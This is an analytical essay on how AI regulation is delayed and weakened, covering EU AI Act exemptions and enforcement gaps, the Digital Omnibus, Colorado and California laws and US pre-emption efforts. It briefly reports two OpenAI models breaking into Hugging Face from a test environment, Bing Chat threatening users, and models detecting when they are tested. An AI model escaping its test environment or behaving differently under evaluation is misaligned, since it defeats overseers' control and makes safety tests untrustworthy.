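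Economists have studied this pattern for decades under the name vintage-differentiated regulation, meaning rules whose strictness depends on when a plant or product entered use. Most of this work concerns pollution. In the United States, the Clean Air Act set tougher standards for new power stations than for old ones, and an old station could lose its exemption if its owner modified it substantially. Robert Stavins explains in *Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation* (2006) why legislators like such rules. Fitting pollution controls to a new plant usually costs less than adding them to an old one, and changing the rules for existing owners seems unfair. Existing owners can also lobby, unlike the owners of plants not yet built. But strict rules for new plants make old ones relatively cheap to keep, so owners replace them more slowly, and under some conditions pollution ends up higher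 than with no regulation at all.

Howard Gruenspecht argued similarly in *Differentiated Regulation* (1982) that tighter exhaust standards raise the price of new cars, so drivers keep older, dirtier ones for longer. There is stronger evidence for the delay in replacement than for the extra pollution. *Differential Environmental Regulation* (1993), by Nelson, Tietenberg and Donihue, studied 44 American electric utilities between 1969 and 1983. It found that regulation raised the average age of the utilities' plant, but that the plant's age had no statistically significant effect on emissions.

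The argument for exempting old plants applies only partly to AI. A company that built a credit-scoring program in 2018 may no longer have the training data that the Act would require it to document, so it could be impossible to make the program comply. A company that designs a program in 2026 can plan to keep its training data, because the Act's text has been public since 2024.

The exemption is also more generous for software than for power stations. Nobody can copy a power station built in 1965, so the number of exempt stations only falls, whereas under recital 39 a company can sell new copies of an exempt program for as long as customers want them. The number of employers using exempt hiring software could therefore rise after December 2027, especially if exempt programs are cheaper. Some employers may still prefer a compliant program, for instance to help defend themselves against discrimination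 claims.

### How long an AI product can stay unchanged

The main reply to these worries is that AI products change too often for the exemption to last. A hiring program not updated since 2027 would probably look outdated by 2031, and any company that modernised it would have to comply. This also gives companies less reason to rush, because a program sold unfinished in November 2027 to beat the deadline will soon need repairs, and a large enough repair would end the exemption.

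The strength of the reply depends on what counts as a significant change. The Commission's recital 177 equates it in substance with a "substantial modification". The Act defines this elsewhere as a change that the provider did not plan for in the system's first conformity assessment (the check against the Act's requirements before sale) and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. The European Commission's *Recital 128* gives a change of operating system or software architecture as an example. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) explains that the law treats a substantially modified system as a new AI system, which needs a new assessment.

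Schnurr applies this test to a hiring program like the one in Ghent. In his clearest case, a retailer starts using the program to judge its own staff for promotion, feeds it attendance and performance records, and adds a feature that analyses candidates' video recordings. He considers this likely to be a substantial modification. He then describes smaller changes whose status is uncertain:

- the retailer uses the program for all its vacancies, having bought it for entry-level jobs
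- the retailer retrains it on the latest twelve months of applications, which may shift its accuracy for some groups
- the retailer adjusts the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off for the shortlist
- the seller replaces the general-purpose model inside the program with a newer version

Most of these changes are ordinary maintenance. If all of them ended the exemption, few hiring programs would keep it for more than a year or two. If none did, a company could improve its program considerably over a decade without ever having to comply. *Update Opacity* (2026) takes a fairly broad view of which changes matter for high-risk systems, including new alert thresholds and a move from supporting decisions to making them automatically.

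The test for a substantial modification is hard to apply to older systems because it compares a change with what the provider planned in the first conformity assessment, and an exempt system has never had one. A regulator could argue that the company therefore planned for no changes at all, so any change affecting safety or fairness ends the exemption. The company could reply that a program that never had to meet the Act's requirements can't become less compliant with them. The law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte argues that the test for older systems differs from the ordinary one because it depends on the original design.

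The Commission could settle much of this in guidelines, which the AI Office was preparing in June 2026. Schnurr recommends listing which changes count as significant and which don't, as EU guidance on medical devices already does. The medical device guidance also covers older products that may stay on sale during a transition unless their makers change them significantly.

The exemption will probably last much longer for some products than for others. A program that depends on another company's language model may lose the exemption when that company withdraws the model. A credit-scoring formula that a bank built itself and can run for years on its own computers could keep it for a long time. Hogan Lovells also expected that many systems with a narrow purpose would not be significantly redesigned. If so, the exemption will last longest for the simple scoring tools that banks, insurers and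 employers use on large numbers of people.

### Duties without penalties

The table compares the date on which each duty applies with the first date on which a breach could lead to a penalty.

| Duty | Applies from | First possible penalty | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: original bans | 2 February 2025 | 2 August 2026 | 18 months |
| EU: general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2026 | 12 months |
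| South Korea: AI Basic Act | 22 January 2026 | 22 January 2027 at the earliest | At least 12 months |
| EU: ban on AI-made sexual images | 2 December 2026 | 2 December 2026 | None on paper |
| New York: RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 | None on paper |
| Colorado: SB 26-189 | 1 January 2027 | Two weeks after a court ruling | Unknown |

The EU AI Act deliberately delayed fines for providers of general-purpose models. Article 101 allows the Commission to fine them up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Article 113 started the rest of the Act's penalty chapter on 2 August 2025 but delayed Article 101 by a year. The Commission also had to wait until August 2026 for its powers to demand documents from providers, evaluate their models and order corrections. A provider that ignored a duty in October 2025 was breaking the law, but the Commission could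 do little except ask it to stop.

Simmons & Simmons warned that companies could face private lawsuits from August 2025 over new models that broke the rules, before penalties took effect. A claimant would still have had to prove the breach without help from a regulator that could inspect the model.

An incident in July 2026 showed the risk of a lag between duties and enforcement. OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face from a test environment. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post, according to 高. The duty to report serious incidents had applied for almost a year, but it is unclear whether it covered this one, because the Act largely leaves out models that are still in development. Either way, the Commission's power to compel OpenAI to hand over its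 records did not begin until days later.

### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

When the Commission's new powers began, Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that it could restrict a model's access to the market as well as fine its provider. According to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to do so. By 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described incidents at AI labs as the first test of the new regime.

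A request for information is an early step. The Commission must give a model provider its preliminary findings and a chance to respond before fining it. Investigations of large technology companies often take years, so the first fine may come long after fines become possible.

The Commission has also opened three channels for outsiders to report problems to the AI Office. Anyone can complain about suspected breaches in the areas the office supervises. Companies that build on a general-purpose model can complain that the model's provider has not met its duties on documentation, copyright or security. People who work with AI providers can report breaches confidentially. These channels matter because the office has few people to look for breaches itself. Its model evaluation unit had 36 staff in late July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

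The Omnibus made the office the sole supervisor of most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, such as a chatbot from the firm that trained the underlying model. The office also supervises AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. For all these systems, it can enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until a company cooperates. If a national authority asks it to look into a suspected breach, it has four months to say whether it will act.

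The European Union added a duty to give the office adequate resources, but only "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so the office still depends on the EU's annual budget. The office may benefit more from its power to recover costs from companies that broke the rules, and from having five years to act on a breach, which for a continuing breach start on the day it ends. A small office can therefore act on a breach late, though this does little for people harmed in the meantime.

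### National authorities that do not yet exist

Most companies that use AI answer to national authorities. If a call centre in one member state uses banned software to read its workers' emotions, that state has to investigate and set the fine. Each state had to designate its authorities and notify the Commission of a single contact point by 2 August 2025. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 had reported a contact point, according to a European Parliament briefing that 高 cites. More may have done so since, but the power to enforce the bans began in August 2026 whether or not a country had an authority in place.

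In a country without a working authority, the bans are in much the same position as in 2025. Workers can sue their employer or rely on data protection and employment law, but they have nobody to complain to under the AI Act. The delay could also weaken the high-risk duties. Those duties will help a rejected job candidate in December 2027 only if her country has by then hired people who can examine hiring software.

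### Promises and court orders

South Korea's government has promised to hold back fines, which can reach 30 million won (roughly $20,000). Because the law itself is unchanged, the government can extend the pause without going back to the legislature, and companies can't be sure when it will end. The fines are small enough that an order to correct a breach, or bad publicity, may matter more to a large company.

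Colorado's delay depends on a federal court. LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026) traces the delay to a lawsuit xAI filed on 9 April 2026 to block the state's original AI law. The US Department of Justice joined the case on xAI's side on 24 April, and three days later a magistrate judge suspended enforcement at the request of both parties. The legislature then replaced the law with SB 26-189, but the suspension carried over to the new law.

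The state can start enforcing only after several steps:

1. The Attorney General finishes writing the rules, which are due by 1 January 2027.
2. xAI has 28 days to ask the court for a preliminary injunction, an order that would block the law while the case continues.
3. The court rules on the request, with no deadline.
4. The suspension ends 14 days after the ruling, unless xAI wins.

If the Attorney General finishes the rules on the last permitted day, xAI has until 29 January to file its request, and the law will have applied for weeks before the judge begins to consider it. The Attorney General had in any case said that he would not enforce the law until the rules were complete. Since only he can enforce it, a Coloradan whose landlord ignores the new duty to explain a rejection will have no remedy under this law in early 2027. LawFuel still advises companies to prepare for 1 January, because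 the suspension could end quickly and the duties will already apply.

Federal opposition could slow enforcement in other states too. President Trump's December 2025 executive order announced a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Colorado case shows that a lawsuit can suspend a law before a judge rules on its validity.

### New York hires its first regulators

New York's RAISE Act has no built-in lag, so enforcement from January depends on whether the state has the staff. On 21 September 2026, Governor Hochul announced the first full-time hire for DIGIT, the new oversight office. Marc Gilman, a former head of compliance at an AI security company, will be its deputy director (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). He joined a little over three months before the law was due to take effect. The office will receive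 incident reports and quarterly risk assessments, produce annual reports on the safety of frontier models and recommend changes to the law.

DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November, and large developers must register by 1 January. A week after the portal opened, New York Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to bring cases under the RAISE Act. The unit had a leader but was still hiring, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Her office can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. DIGIT can impose some penalties itself for failures to file disclosures or pay fees.

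New York is better prepared than most EU countries were when their duties began, and its task is narrower, since only a handful of companies train models large enough to fall under the law. Much of the early work will be clerical, such as checking that developers have registered and filed their reports on time. But judging whether a safety framework describes a company's real practice requires engineers who understand frontier models, and AI companies can pay them far more than a state can. The fees that large developers must pay to fund the state's oversight may help, but the office will start work in January having only begun to recruit its staff.

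## How risk-management duties come to be postponed

Legacy exemptions and slow enforcement weaken a duty after lawmakers have set its start date. Lawmakers can also postpone the duty, or remove it before it takes effect. The EU, Colorado and California have each done one of these, and each time they delayed or cut back the duty to manage risk more than any other.

A company can meet a disclosure duty mostly on its own. If the company in Ghent had to tell candidates that a program scores their CVs, it could add a sentence to its application page. Article 9 requires far more work. The company must choose which groups to test the program on, how to measure its accuracy, and how large a gap between men's and women's scores is acceptable. The Act gives no figures, so the company waits for a technical standard, and the committee writing the standard needs a settled legal text. Products that need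 an outside inspection also depend on assessment bodies, which a national authority must first approve, and some countries have yet to set up that authority. If anyone in this chain is late, companies can say with some justification that they don't yet know how to comply.

### Standards that missed two deadlines

In May 2023 the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for standards on high-risk AI, according to the European Parliament's research service. The Parliament and the Council did not sign the Act until thirteen months later, so the committees began work while lawmakers were still changing the text. They missed their first deadline, April 2025. In June 2025 the Commission updated its request and extended the deadline to August, which they also missed.

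One standard had come out by October 2026, and the rest were still in development. The finished standard covers quality management, meaning how a company that provides AI systems organises its own work. A company that follows it may have good procedures for checking its hiring software but still has no agreed limit on how much bias is acceptable.

Part of the difficulty is that the same standards must serve healthcare, policing and education, as the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo points out in Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026). She argues that a standard that works in one sector may be almost useless in another.

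A missing standard doesn't legally prevent the rules from applying, because standards are voluntary and a company may prove compliance in other ways. Caroli (2025) made this point in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus* on the day the Commission proposed the delay. The rules can't be enforced without national authorities, so she considered slow governments a bigger cause of the delay than slow standards.

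Standards still matter in practice because, without them, each company would have to devise its own method and persuade a regulator that it was good enough, and authorities in 27 countries could reach different answers. A large software company can afford lawyers and engineers to handle that risk, but the company in Ghent may not be able to.

### A movable date becomes a fixed one

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), the first version of the Digital Omnibus on AI, appeared on 19 November 2025, less than nine months before the high-risk rules were due to start. The Commission had received 718 responses to three consultations that spring and 513 to a call for evidence in the autumn. It concluded that late standards, late guidance and missing authorities threatened to raise costs and slow innovation. It initially estimated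 that the whole proposal would save between €297 million and €433 million.

The Commission wanted the start date to depend on when help for companies was available. Once enough standards, guidelines or "common specifications" (technical rules the Commission adopts itself) were ready, it would have issued a decision. The high-risk rules would have applied to Annex III systems six months after that decision and to Annex I products twelve months after it. If no decision came, they would have applied anyway, to Annex III systems on 2 December 2027 and to Annex I products on 2 August 2028.

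Caroli saw a perverse incentive in this plan, because a company that wanted the latest possible date would gain by slowing the standards down. The EU's data protection authorities worried that a movable deadline might leave companies and the public unsure of the law. The Parliament and the Council dropped the trigger and made the two last-resort dates the start dates, sixteen months later than the original for Annex III and twelve months later for Annex I.

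The choice may not have delayed the Annex III rules by much. For them to start before December 2027, the Commission would have had to issue its decision before June 2027. With one standard finished by October 2026, it could probably have done so only by treating its own guidelines as enough.

European Union lawmakers gave their reasons for the postponement in two recitals of the final text. In recital 2 they wrote that late standards and late national arrangements had made compliance more burdensome than expected. In recital 40 they added that these delays would "jeopardise the effective entry into application" of the rules and would raise costs too much to justify keeping the original date. Both recitals concern the readiness of companies and governments, and neither includes an estimate of how many people high-risk systems might harm during the extra months.

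The Commission produced no impact assessment for the amendments, arguing that they were technical and that there were no real alternatives to compare. It also expected no change in the Act's effect on fundamental rights, since the same systems would face the same requirements. This reasoning assumes that a duty is unchanged if only its date moves. Caroli accepted that there had been neither time nor data for a proper assessment, but rejected the word "technical" because some of the amendments reopened points that negotiators had fought over.

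She also criticised putting the delay into a larger package, and estimated that a separate amendment to the start date could have passed within a couple of months. The Omnibus took eight months and became law days before the deadline it was meant to move. Until then, careful companies had to pay to prepare for August 2026, while those that gambled on a delay did not.

### What the data protection authorities wanted to keep

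The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, reviewed the proposal in January 2026. In their *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026*, they accepted that some of the reasons for delay were at least partly objective and not fully under the Commission's control. They were still concerned about fundamental rights at a time when AI was changing quickly, and noted that the delay would increase the number of older systems exempt from the rules.

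Lawmakers were invited to consider splitting the high-risk duties and keeping the original date for some of them, such as transparency. This was practical because an employer needs no technical standard to tell candidates that software is helping to judge them. Lawmakers instead postponed Sections 1, 2 and 3 of the high-risk chapter together, including that duty. Job applicants will therefore wait sixteen more months for a simple notice because engineers haven't agreed on how to measure bias.

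The authorities had more success with registration. Makers of software for a sensitive area such as hiring can decide that their product isn't high-risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow task, but they must then register it in a public EU database. The Commission proposed abolishing that duty. The authorities warned that this would tempt companies to claim the exemption without much thought, and the final law keeps the duty but requires less information.

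In its announcement of the opinion, the EDPB also asked lawmakers to keep any delay as short as possible, but they chose the latest dates the proposal allowed.

### More time to prepare for the same rules

Raposo criticised the Omnibus from the opposite direction. She thinks the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that its main faults are in the content of its rules. In her view, the delay gives everyone "more time to remain uncertain". A company that couldn't comply in 2026 because a standard was missing may still be waiting for it in December 2027. Few assessment bodies can inspect a product under several EU laws at once, and it remains unclear how the various authorities will work together.

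The Omnibus also delayed support for companies. Each member state was due to have a regulatory sandbox, a supervised scheme in which companies can test AI systems, by August 2026. The deadline is now August 2027, four months before the Annex III duties begin. A small company that hoped to test its hiring software with a regulator's help will have little time to do so.

She is a little harsh in calling the changes cosmetic. The Omnibus narrowed the definition of a safety component, simplified the approval of assessment bodies and allowed earlier testing for bias. Lawmakers also wrote in recital 40 that the Commission should have guidance and standards ready in due time. If most of the standards appear during 2027, the delay will have served its purpose. If they don't, the reasons lawmakers gave in 2026 will also justify another postponement in 2027, which they could enact by amending the date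 in the law.

Campaigners drew a similar lesson, though they want the rules to stay strong. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus*, which summarises a joint analysis with groups including Amnesty International, warned that reopening a law before it applies sets a precedent, because powerful companies can then treat the preparation period as a second chance to weaken the law. Colorado's experience supports this warning.

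### Colorado's duty of care never took effect

Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's first AI law in May 2024, and it was due to take effect on 1 February 2026. It required developers and deployers to use reasonable care to protect people from discrimination by AI in important decisions, such as those about jobs, loans and housing. Deployers also had to run a risk-management programme, assess each system's impact every year, and give affected people notices, explanations of adverse decisions and a chance to appeal to a human. Polis had doubts about the law when he signed it and asked the legislature to improve it before it took effect.

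Colorado legislators tried to rewrite the state's AI Act in a special session in August 2025, failed to agree, and moved its start date to 30 June 2026. Enforcement was suspended in April 2026 after xAI sued and the Justice Department intervened. On 14 May, less than seven weeks before the new start date, Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement law, SB 26-189.

The replacement law kept notices, record-keeping and human review but dropped the duty of care, risk programmes and impact assessments. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy and civil liberties group, complained that it removes "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

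Colorado's 2024 law pointed companies to guidance that already existed, including a risk-management framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Companies could have started work on their risk-management programmes as soon as Governor Polis signed the law, so late standards can't explain the state's retreat.

The lawsuit only partly explains the delay. The legislature replaced the law before any court had ruled on xAI's claims. The federal intervention probably made legislators more eager to settle, but they had already delayed the law once, more than seven months before xAI sued. The governor's doubts and companies' complaints about cost also predated the lawsuit.

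The delay may have helped the law's opponents. If the risk programmes had begun in February 2026, companies would already have spent much of the money by May, and some rejected applicants might have had an impact assessment to cite. Instead, all the costs were still to come, and nobody had yet benefited from the law.

### California replaces safety duties with publication

In California the substantive duties never became law. Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have made developers of the largest models responsible for preventing catastrophic harm. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, also by Wiener.

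| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (signed in 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a dangerous model | Forbidden if it created an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No general ban; the developer follows its own framework |
| Safeguards | Reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Those the developer describes in its framework |
| Emergency shutdown | The developer must be able to shut the model down before it starts training | No such duty |
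| Outside audit | Every year from January 2026 | None |
| Published safety plan | Yes, with redactions | Yes, with redactions |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |

SB 1047 and SB 53 differ most clearly when a developer releases a model. Suppose the developer's tests show that a new model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, and its safeguards are weak. Under SB 1047, the state could have argued in court that the release was unlawful because the risk was unreasonable. Under SB 53, the state would first have to check what the developer had promised in its safety framework. If the framework was vague about such a case, the release might not breach it.

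Newsom objected to SB 1047 mainly because it singled out models by size and cost. He argued that a smaller, specialised model could be just as dangerous, so the bill might give the public a false sense of security. He also complained that it ignored whether a system was used in a risky setting. SB 53 resolves neither complaint, since it still selects models by the computing power used to train them and reserves its heavier duties for companies with high revenue.

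SB 53 placed a lighter burden on developers than SB 1047 would have. It largely required companies to publish the kind of safety policy that several of them already had. OpenAI, Google and Meta had opposed SB 1047, but Anthropic endorsed SB 53. An expert group that Newsom set up after vetoing SB 1047 had also recommended more transparency. Legislators removed a requirement for outside audits from SB 53 before the final vote. As a result, the first compulsory audits of frontier developers in the United States are due in Illinois in 2028, two years later than SB 1047 would have required them in California.

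### Disclosure duties slip too

These cases suggest that legislatures tend to postpone or drop risk-management duties and leave disclosure duties alone, although they have moved some disclosure duties too.

| Duty | Original start | Later start | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: high-risk systems, Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| EU: high-risk products, Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |
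| EU: marking of AI content by older systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 | 4 months |
| California SB 942: marking of AI content | 1 January 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 7 months |
| Colorado: notices to people | 1 February 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 11 months |
| Colorado: duty of care and impact assessments | 1 February 2026 | None | Repealed |

California's SB 942, which Governor Newsom signed in 2024, requires the most widely used generative AI services to offer a free tool for detecting their content and to embed hidden marks in it. In 2025 the state delayed the law's start from January 2026 to the day in August 2026 when the EU's marking duty was due to begin.

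In the EU, by contrast, the Commission proposed giving providers of generative systems already on the market six more months to start marking the systems' output, but the Parliament and the Council cut this to four. In recital 38, they explained that providers needed time to adapt without disrupting the market.

Marking duties are a kind of disclosure duty, but they require engineering. A provider has to build a mark that software can detect and that survives when someone crops a picture or converts a file. The duty to tell people that they are talking to a chatbot needs only a line of text, and the EU didn't postpone it. Whether a duty depends on unfinished technical work therefore seems to predict delay better than its legal category does. Colorado's notices are an exception, since they needed little engineering and were delayed only because they were in the same law as the contested duties.

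Risk-management duties can also start on time without standards. By October 2026 the Commission hadn't requested a standard for general-purpose models, yet their makers have had to mitigate systemic risks since August 2025. They rely on the code of practice instead. The code was easier to arrange than the high-risk rules because only a few companies build such models and a single office supervises them.

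The ban on AI-made sexual images is an even stronger counterexample. The same Omnibus that gave makers of hiring software sixteen more months gave makers of image generators just over four months to put "reasonable and adequate" safeguards in place. That phrase is no more precise than the "acceptable" risk in Article 9. Recital 12 lists possible measures, such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse and filtering its output, but leaves companies to work out which would be enough. Lawmakers accepted this uncertainty because they considered the harm grave and the need urgent. Late standards made it harder to start the high-risk rules on time, but they did not force lawmakers to postpone them.

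### Federal efforts to override state laws

In the United States, the federal government could also stop state duties before they begin. Federal law can pre-empt state law, which makes conflicting state rules unenforceable. By early December 2026, no federal law pre-empting state AI laws had passed, and the state laws still stood.

In November 2025, Republicans in Congress were again circulating language to block states from enforcing their AI laws, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. On 11 December, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which created the task force that challenges state AI laws in court and cut off some federal broadband money to states whose AI laws the administration considers "onerous". The Markup reported in *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025) that California had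 enacted more AI rules than any other state since 2016.

An executive order can't repeal a state law, as EPIC's director, Alan Butler, argued within days of Trump signing his, and states kept legislating. Six months later, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were regulating AI more and more. Apart from Colorado's, the laws described here show little visible effect from the order. New York finalised its frontier law three months after Trump signed it, and Illinois followed in July.

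The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, tried another route. On 1 July 2026 it voted to seek comments on a policy statement under which laws like Colorado's would give way wherever they conflict with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC replied that the agency has no authority to pre-empt state law. Colorado had replaced its original law almost seven weeks before the vote, and the statement was still a proposal in late November.

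Congress could settle the matter, and its proposals have become narrower. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft that Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June 2026. The draft would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years and added federal duties in return. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists those duties as transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and rules on independent verification organisations.

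In July the two representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act with Scott Franklin, another Republican. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill would set national rules on risk frameworks, audits and incident reports, with duties that vary by the size of the developer. States could no longer impose new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws. States could still regulate companies that use AI, so much of Colorado's new law would probably survive.

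On 19 November Trahan published a revised explanation of the bill that calls for "floor preemption", under which federal law would set a minimum and states could keep stricter rules. Broadband Breakfast reported that the bill's authors were rewriting it along these lines before Democrats take control of the House in January 2027. It also asked who would decide whether a state's law is stricter. A state might have shorter reporting deadlines than the federal law but weaker audits, and companies and states would probably disagree about which law was more protective.

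Duties that haven't started are the most vulnerable to being displaced by federal law. California's developers have already published their frameworks, and a federal law wouldn't erase what the public has learned from them. Illinois's audit requirement doesn't start for more than a year, and Congress could displace it before anyone has carried out an audit.

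## The argument over requiring disclosure first

Late standards and political pressure explain much of why legislatures postpone risk-management duties, but there is also a principled case for requiring disclosure first. Its defenders say that developers hold information regulators need, that a mistaken disclosure rule does less damage than a mistaken safety rule, that publicity makes companies more careful, and that a modest law can pass now and be expanded later. There are serious objections to each claim. Economists have also worked out when it is better to learn about a technology before restricting it, and their answer depends heavily on the hazard.

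### What developers know and governments don't

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written for the expert group that Governor Newsom set up after he vetoed SB 1047, argued that better information should come early. The companies that build the most capable models know more than anyone else about what those models can do and how they fail. Without that knowledge, legislators have to guess which dangers companies should test for and which test results should stop a release.

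The experts borrowed the idea of an "evidence dilemma" from the International AI Safety Report, a review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. A government that acts on thin evidence may impose a useless rule, while one that waits for strong evidence may act too late. They propose starting with rules that produce evidence, such as duties to publish safety practices and report incidents, and protection for outside researchers who test the models.

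Companies were revealing little of this voluntarily. The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index scored 14 major developers on what they published, and the averages were 47% for information about risks, 31% for efforts to reduce those risks, and 15% for the effects of their models after release. A government could use the missing information when it buys AI systems, writes rules and decides which companies to investigate.

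Bommasani and colleagues call their approach "trust but verify". They argue that governments should draw on developers' expertise but have someone else check their claims, because transparency by itself is "often insufficient". Their evidence comes from older industries, where the people with the best information had the strongest reasons to distort it. Tobacco companies confirmed the dangers of smoking in their own research while paying for public statements that stressed doubt. ExxonMobil's researchers modelled global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy while the company publicly called such projections speculative.

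The California experts did not argue for disclosure alone, although they took no position on any bill and SB 53 does not require outside checks.

Critics reply that, without those checks, companies choose what to reveal. According to Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit*, SB 53 requires companies to describe what they are doing but not to prove that it works. The law doesn't define an adequate risk assessment or require any particular test. A company could therefore publish an accurate account of the tests its model passed and never run one it might fail. The bill also bans false statements, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), but that ban would catch a false claim more easily than a missing test.

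When no law applies, a company can be selective about what it discloses. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat assistant began threatening some users. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) points out that Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on what had caused them. Other developers could have learned from such a report, but Microsoft had little to gain by writing one.

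### Whether thin evidence is a reason to wait

The information argument is part of a wider dispute about "evidence-based" AI policy. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors argued that policymakers should meet a high standard of evidence before adopting "highly committal" policies. By that standard, a duty to file a report needs less evidence than a ban on releasing certain models, because it commits a government to little. The paper proposed four milestones: a classification of risks, research on how much AI adds to each risk, a classification of possible policies, and a plan matching policies to circumstances.

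Casper and colleagues found the milestones too vague to tell when policymakers had reached them. Researchers had arguably already met the first one with a public database of AI risks that predates the article. Casper and colleagues also objected that five of the seventeen authors had company ties the article didn't disclose. The article later gained a note that several authors had unlisted affiliations, without naming them.

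Their larger complaint is that the available evidence is skewed. Researchers can easily test whether a chatbot makes openly racist remarks, but subtler bias is harder to measure and gets less attention. Many of the researchers work for, or are funded by, companies that regulation would affect. The evidence also can't include kinds of accident that haven't happened yet. The space shuttle Challenger had flown successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986, and that record helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings. Industries have exploited such uncertainty before by asking for more research on tobacco, acid rain and climate change while governments put off acting.

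Casper and colleagues still accept part of the case for requiring disclosure first. They separate "substantive" regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems (as a ban on an ingredient does for food), from "process" regulation, which governs how developers go about it (as a nutrition label requirement does). In their view, limited knowledge can justify postponing substantive rules, but it makes process rules more urgent because process rules produce the missing knowledge.

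They list fifteen process rules that a government could adopt straight away. Most are disclosure duties, such as registering models and reporting incidents, and SB 53 has since enacted at least six of the fifteen. The list also includes risk assessments by independent third parties and a power for courts to compare one developer's safety documents with its competitors'. When they surveyed six countries and the EU in February 2025, none had given courts that power or fully required the independent assessments.

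Supporters and critics of requiring disclosure first both want companies to produce information early. They disagree about whether independent reviewers should check it from the start and how much evidence a government needs before it also imposes safety duties.

Some duties combine process and substance. Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires testing, which is process, and limits the remaining risk, which is substance. Uncertainty about how much bias is acceptable is a reason to delay the limit but a poor reason to delay the testing, since regulators would need the test results to set a sensible limit.

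### What a mistaken rule costs

Mistakes in disclosure duties also do less harm than mistakes in safety standards. If a law requires developers to register any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power, and the threshold is badly chosen, some companies will fill in unnecessary forms. A mistaken safety standard could keep a useful product off the market or force a whole industry to follow a poor method.

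Laws that require specific tests could lock in poor methods, because the science of testing AI is young. Casper and colleagues cite a study which found that many benchmarks meant to show whether AI systems are harmless mostly measured general ability. If a government had written those benchmarks into law, companies could have met the safety standard by building more capable models. Models can also often detect when they are being tested, as Bommasani and colleagues note, so a fixed legal test might measure only how a model behaves during tests.

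Defenders of requiring disclosure first also argue that the burden is light, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had publicly committed to risk assessments before any American state required them to publish a safety framework. This argument is weaker for duties that need new engineering, such as marking AI-made images.

One reply is that governments can also lock in bad practice by doing nothing. The internet's designers wrote its first protocols for a small group of users who trusted one another. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, lost control of a program he had released to count the machines on the network. It compromised 5% to 10% of them within a day and disabled or slowed much of the network. Researchers had warned about the weaknesses years earlier, but policymakers dealt with individual incidents and left the basic design alone, and businesses then built on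 it. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that early choices matter and that the chance to make them may not last.

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock urge governments to preserve their ability to respond to very powerful AI. On that view, a cheap, easily changed rule is attractive only if the government can still change course later.

A weak disclosure rule can make stricter rules harder to adopt. The first American regulation of cigarettes, in 1966, required a single line on each packet warning that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". Companies had lobbied for that wording over stronger warnings, and had fought a proposal in South Dakota to print a skull and crossbones. Federal law then overrode stricter state efforts, so an inexpensive warning protected companies from ones that might have cost them more. A federal AI disclosure law could similarly displace state audits.

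### How publication might deter

Publication may also make companies behave better before any regulator steps in. Casper and colleagues describe how this could happen through the courts. A disclosure law requires a company to write down the dangers it finds. If the company releases the product anyway and someone is hurt, the victim's lawyer can use the document to show that the company knew about the danger. This gives managers a reason to fix the danger before release.

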